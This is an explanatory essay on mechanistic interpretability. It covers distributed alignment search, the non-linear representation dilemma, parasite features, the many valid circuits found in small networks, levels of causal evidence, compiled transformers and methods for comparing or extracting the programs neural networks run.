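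*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, or DAS, which learns such directions. In the description of *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), it rotates both states, swaps the coordinates that should hold the variable, and rotates back. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new state is

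$$h' = h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

Training adjusts $R$ so that the network's answers after these swaps match the program's. The network and the program stay fixed, and the researcher chooses how many directions to use.

One early test used a network that receives two pairs of objects. It should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The natural program checks each pair separately, then compares the results. Geiger and his co-workers found no set of neurons that matched this program, but they did find a match after rotating the network's activations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to also learn the number of directions, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca appeared to decide whether a price lay between two limits by storing two yes-or-no values, one for each limit.

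*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) tested the adding example on GPT-2 Small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, using DAS with 256 directions at each layer. Up to layer 4, the model's state matched programs that keep the three numbers separate. At layer 11, it matched only the program that has already added all three. In the layers between, every partial sum matched for some pairs of inputs but not for others. The sum $x+y$ matched best, probably because GPT-2 has access to $x$ but not $z$ when it processes $y$.

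The complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, even where the network still represented the numbers separately. If we copy everything about the source input that affects the answer, the network will give the source's answer, whether or not it has added anything yet. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network has computed the sum by that layer. To describe the layers in between, Pîslar and colleagues combined several programs and let the input determine which one applies. They could make this combined program more accurate by leaving more inputs unexplained.

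### When any program fits

A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions. Since some concepts may have a more complicated form, one might want to allow curved maps between the network and the program. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test meaningless if the map can be any reversible function. A network then matches every program for its task, under five assumptions:

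- The possible inputs form a list, as texts do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the program's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

In the adding example, such a map can make the network appear to follow the program when the map is doing the program's computation. The network only turns the state chosen by the map into an answer. Its state for (1, 2, 3) differs from its state for any other input, so the map can label that state "$S=3$, $z=3$". A swap changes the label to "$S=9$, $z=3$", and the map then only has to match this label to some state from which the network outputs 12. This would work just as well for a strange program that first stores $x-y$ and then adds $2y+z$.

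Sutter and colleagues also showed that neural networks can learn such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations matched the natural program well in early layers but much less well in the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are no longer easy to separate there. With a flexible non-linear map, the difference between layers disappeared. The same kind of map reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. But accuracy stayed near 50% for a program that copies the first object, apparently because the map was not powerful enough.

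They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The program stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. A non-linear map achieved a perfect score in matching this program to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It also matched the program to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. A rotation came close to a perfect score only once the largest model was fully trained.

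### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is evidence that the model stores the variable linearly, but they know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

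Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, and it failed. A real variable for the order of the names should work for any names, so a map that works only for the names it was trained on has probably memorised them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this the main criterion. They compare the theorem to an old worry in philosophy that, under a loose enough definition, even a rock runs every program. They accept that a network implements any program that some map fits, because the map would in principle give complete control over the network, but they deny that this always explains anything. If we explain a child's ability to compare pairs of shapes and faces by a stored judgement of "same" or "different", we expect the child to be able to compare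 pairs of arrows too. They cite 2025 work in which variables located by linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task.

I expect this criterion to rule out most lookup tables, but that depends on which new inputs the researcher chooses. A map can work for new names and still fail on sentences with a different structure.

### Linear maps can also mislead

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that restricting the map to linear functions does not solve the problem either. They illustrate this with a made-up rule in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". We wouldn't expect a language model to follow this rule, but it may have one direction for gender and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

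Suppose that gender is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", that the verb coordinate is −0.5 for both, and that a positive verb coordinate produces "are". The two states are then $(-1, -0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. If we replace the component of "man" along the diagonal between the two axes with that of "woman", the state for "man" moves to $(0, 0.5)$, and the model writes "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model doesn't use gender to choose it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a direction that combines features in this way a *parasite feature*, and they found one in Pythia-1B for the invented rule that gender controls the verb.

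The problem is more serious when the proposed program is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, carry a one and add it to the tens. If a model stores the carry, replacing it with the stored value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly more flexible linear map found one that controlled the answer well, but it combined two directions. One distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other raises or lowers the answer by ten.

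Removing both directions lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use the pair, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also doesn't rule out a carry that Llama stores in some non-linear form.

The researchers suggest plotting how the answer changes across the plane that the two directions span. For real noun-verb agreement, singular nouns already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural nouns in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

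### Many circuits in one small network

Even with strict limits on the map, one network can match several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several formulas do this, for example

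$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B), \qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A).$$

Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85, with an average of 536 ways to assign logical operations to the neurons in each. They then started from two programs and looked for places where the network might store the programs' intermediate values. Both programs passed every swap test, with 159 successful placements between them. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

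Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off at four tasks. These toy networks have only four basic inputs, so little data could rule an explanation out. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but want evidence for this. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

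### Matching the evidence to the claim

Part of the confusion comes from treating different kinds of evidence as interchangeable. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and apply them to a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | What the researcher does | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
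|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | predicts refusals from activations | refusal can be read from this layer | whether this layer causes refusals |
| Intervention | changes activations and counts refusals | this change affects refusals on the tested prompts | whether this is the main mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
| Counterfactual | asks what would have made the model refuse one prompt that it answered | this change would have worked in that run | whether it would work in other runs |

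Each level needs stronger evidence than the one above it in the table. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often report evidence from one level as if it supported claims at another. For example, a sparse autoencoder is evidence that a short description fits the activations, but papers sometimes present its features as the model's own concepts. A single counterfactual is easier to check in a language model than in medicine, because anyone with the weights can rerun a prompt with an edited activation. It is hard to know, however, whether the edit changed only the intended concept.

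*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, shows how the levels can diverge. In GPT-2 Small, it found dictionary features that were each strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of these features made the model favour that name less, so the feature had a causal effect. But the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen of them removed at once, so they weren't necessary. On reworded prompts, the features stayed active but had much less effect on the answer, while one attention head kept almost all of its effect.

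### Transformers with a known program

Researchers rarely know which program a trained model runs, so they can't easily check the answers their methods give. One solution is to write the program first and then build a model that runs it. RASP, which Weiss and colleagues published in 2021, is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation selects the positions each token attends to and another combines the values at those positions, as attention does. Other operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

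Two programs can always give the same answer but store different intermediate values. For example, to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 3 exactly once, one program could select, for each position, all positions with the same number and count them. For the list (1, 2, 2), the counts are 1, 2 and 2. A count above 1 reveals a duplicate, so the answer is no. Another program could sort the list and compare it with (1, 2, 3).

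Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained model. They are more useful for identifying methods that give the wrong answer even in an easy case.

### Do two models run the same program?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) used this kind of ground truth to test a way of comparing models without first writing down their programs. Similarly, we can check that 2/4 equals 3/6 without reducing either fraction, by calculating that 2 × 6 equals 4 × 3. The paper defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

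One way to compare two networks is to make variants of each by changing components that don't affect the task, then check how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If a network always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network, the score is 0. If its own variants are closer only half the time, the score is 1, and the two networks count as equivalent.

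Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for the list problem with ten numbers, four based on sorting and two on counting. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, with different sizes and weights. Pairs of networks with the same program got high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score therefore also reflects how closely two different programs are related.

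Sun and Toneva then compared trained models on the task of choosing between two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

The method requires knowing which components don't matter for the task, but Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits, which suggests that there may be more than one way to choose these components. The method also compares activations using linear maps, so two networks that run the same program could get a low score if one stores $t$ where the other stores $t^3$.

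### Extracting a program

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that causal abstraction requires researchers to propose an algorithm before studying the model, and that it works only for tasks where they can specify the whole algorithm. Program extraction is meant to avoid this by deriving the program from the network.

Michaud and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called MIPS. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Suppose that such a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its hidden state might always be close to either −0.7 or 0.9. If we rename these values 0 and 1, we can list what happens at each step:

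| Old state | Next item | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the table for XOR, so the program is a loop with one line of code. MIPS automated these steps. It replaced hidden states with integers, searched for simple formulas that reproduce the table, and wrote the result in Python. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, while GPT-4 solved 30 by writing code. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 could not.

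The method depends on hidden states that form a few tight clusters or a regular grid, which the activations of a large language model generally don't. Researchers can also train a network to be easier to translate. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used interchange interventions during training to make a network follow a program that the researchers had chosen. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues restricted a transformer's operations so that they could convert it into a Python program after training. Like compiled transformers, these networks are examples of what a readable model might look like, but they don't show what an ordinary model has learned.

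For larger models, recent work has mostly recovered algorithms for single tasks, with people doing much of the interpretation. Pîslar and colleagues needed several programs to describe how GPT-2 adds three small numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition. To find the month six months after August, the model would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The account of how Claude counts characters is among the most detailed, but it consists of words and diagrams and can't be run in place of the model.

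### Function vectors

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "tree: noun, run: verb, quick: adverb, fluffy:", it should write "adjective". Todd and colleagues reported in 2023 that a few attention heads carry most of the information about which task the examples demonstrate. They averaged each of these heads' outputs over many prompts for the same task and added up the averages:

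$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{\text{heads } a} \bar{a}_{\text{task}}.$$

The result is called a *function vector*. If we add the vector for opposites to the activation at the end of a prompt that contains only "fast:", the model tends to write "slow", even without examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences, and adding two of them sometimes combined their tasks.

A function vector resembles the name of a function in a program. It selects the operation that later layers perform but doesn't contain the steps, so two models could have equally effective vectors for "opposite" and compute opposites in different ways. The vector also depends on which heads and prompts the researchers average over.

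Sun and Toneva used a method from this work to find the circuit with which GPT-2 labels parts of speech, and compared it with the model's ordinary next-token prediction. The comparison gave a score of 0.48 across all tokens and higher scores for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar. Such comparisons may help break next-token prediction into simpler tasks, but a higher score doesn't show which steps the tasks share.

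### Could the shortest program be the canonical one?

Behaviour alone can't determine which program a model runs. The transformers that sort and those that count give the same answers, so any rule based only on answers would assign them the same program and be wrong about at least one group. A candidate program also has to pass causal tests on the network itself.

That still leaves infinitely many programs because, as Pîslar and colleagues note, one can always add useless steps to a program. Choosing the shortest program would remove those steps. There is also some reason to expect short programs to be right, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point to evidence that neural networks, like people, tend to generalise in ways that compress their data, and that some networks replace memorised answers with a general algorithm during training.

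But the length of a program depends on the language. For the two XOR formulas, it depends on whether "not" counts as a step:

| Steps that count | $(A \text{ or } B)$ and not $(A \text{ and } B)$ | $(A \text{ and not } B)$ or $(B \text{ and not } A)$ |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "or" and "not" | 4 | 5 |
| only "and" and "or" | 3 | 3 |

In a language with XOR built in, a one-step program is shorter than both. For any two general-purpose languages, a theorem shows that the shortest programs for a task differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. But the translator may be far longer than a small program. Also, no procedure finds the shortest program in every case.

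A better measure would include the map between the program and the network, and a list of the cases where the two disagree. A map that works like a lookup table would then be very long, even if the program was short. The measure would penalize many of the arbitrary maps of Sutter and colleagues, but probably not the map for the false carry variable in Llama, which was hardly more complicated than a rotation. Removing that variable's directions exposed it as false, because the model could still add.

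Brevity is therefore most useful for choosing among explanations that have already passed such tests. Even then, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they ask why we should reject a completely different account because it uses one more neuron. If two programs are equally short, we could make the description unique by choosing the one that comes first alphabetically, but we would learn nothing about the model from that choice.
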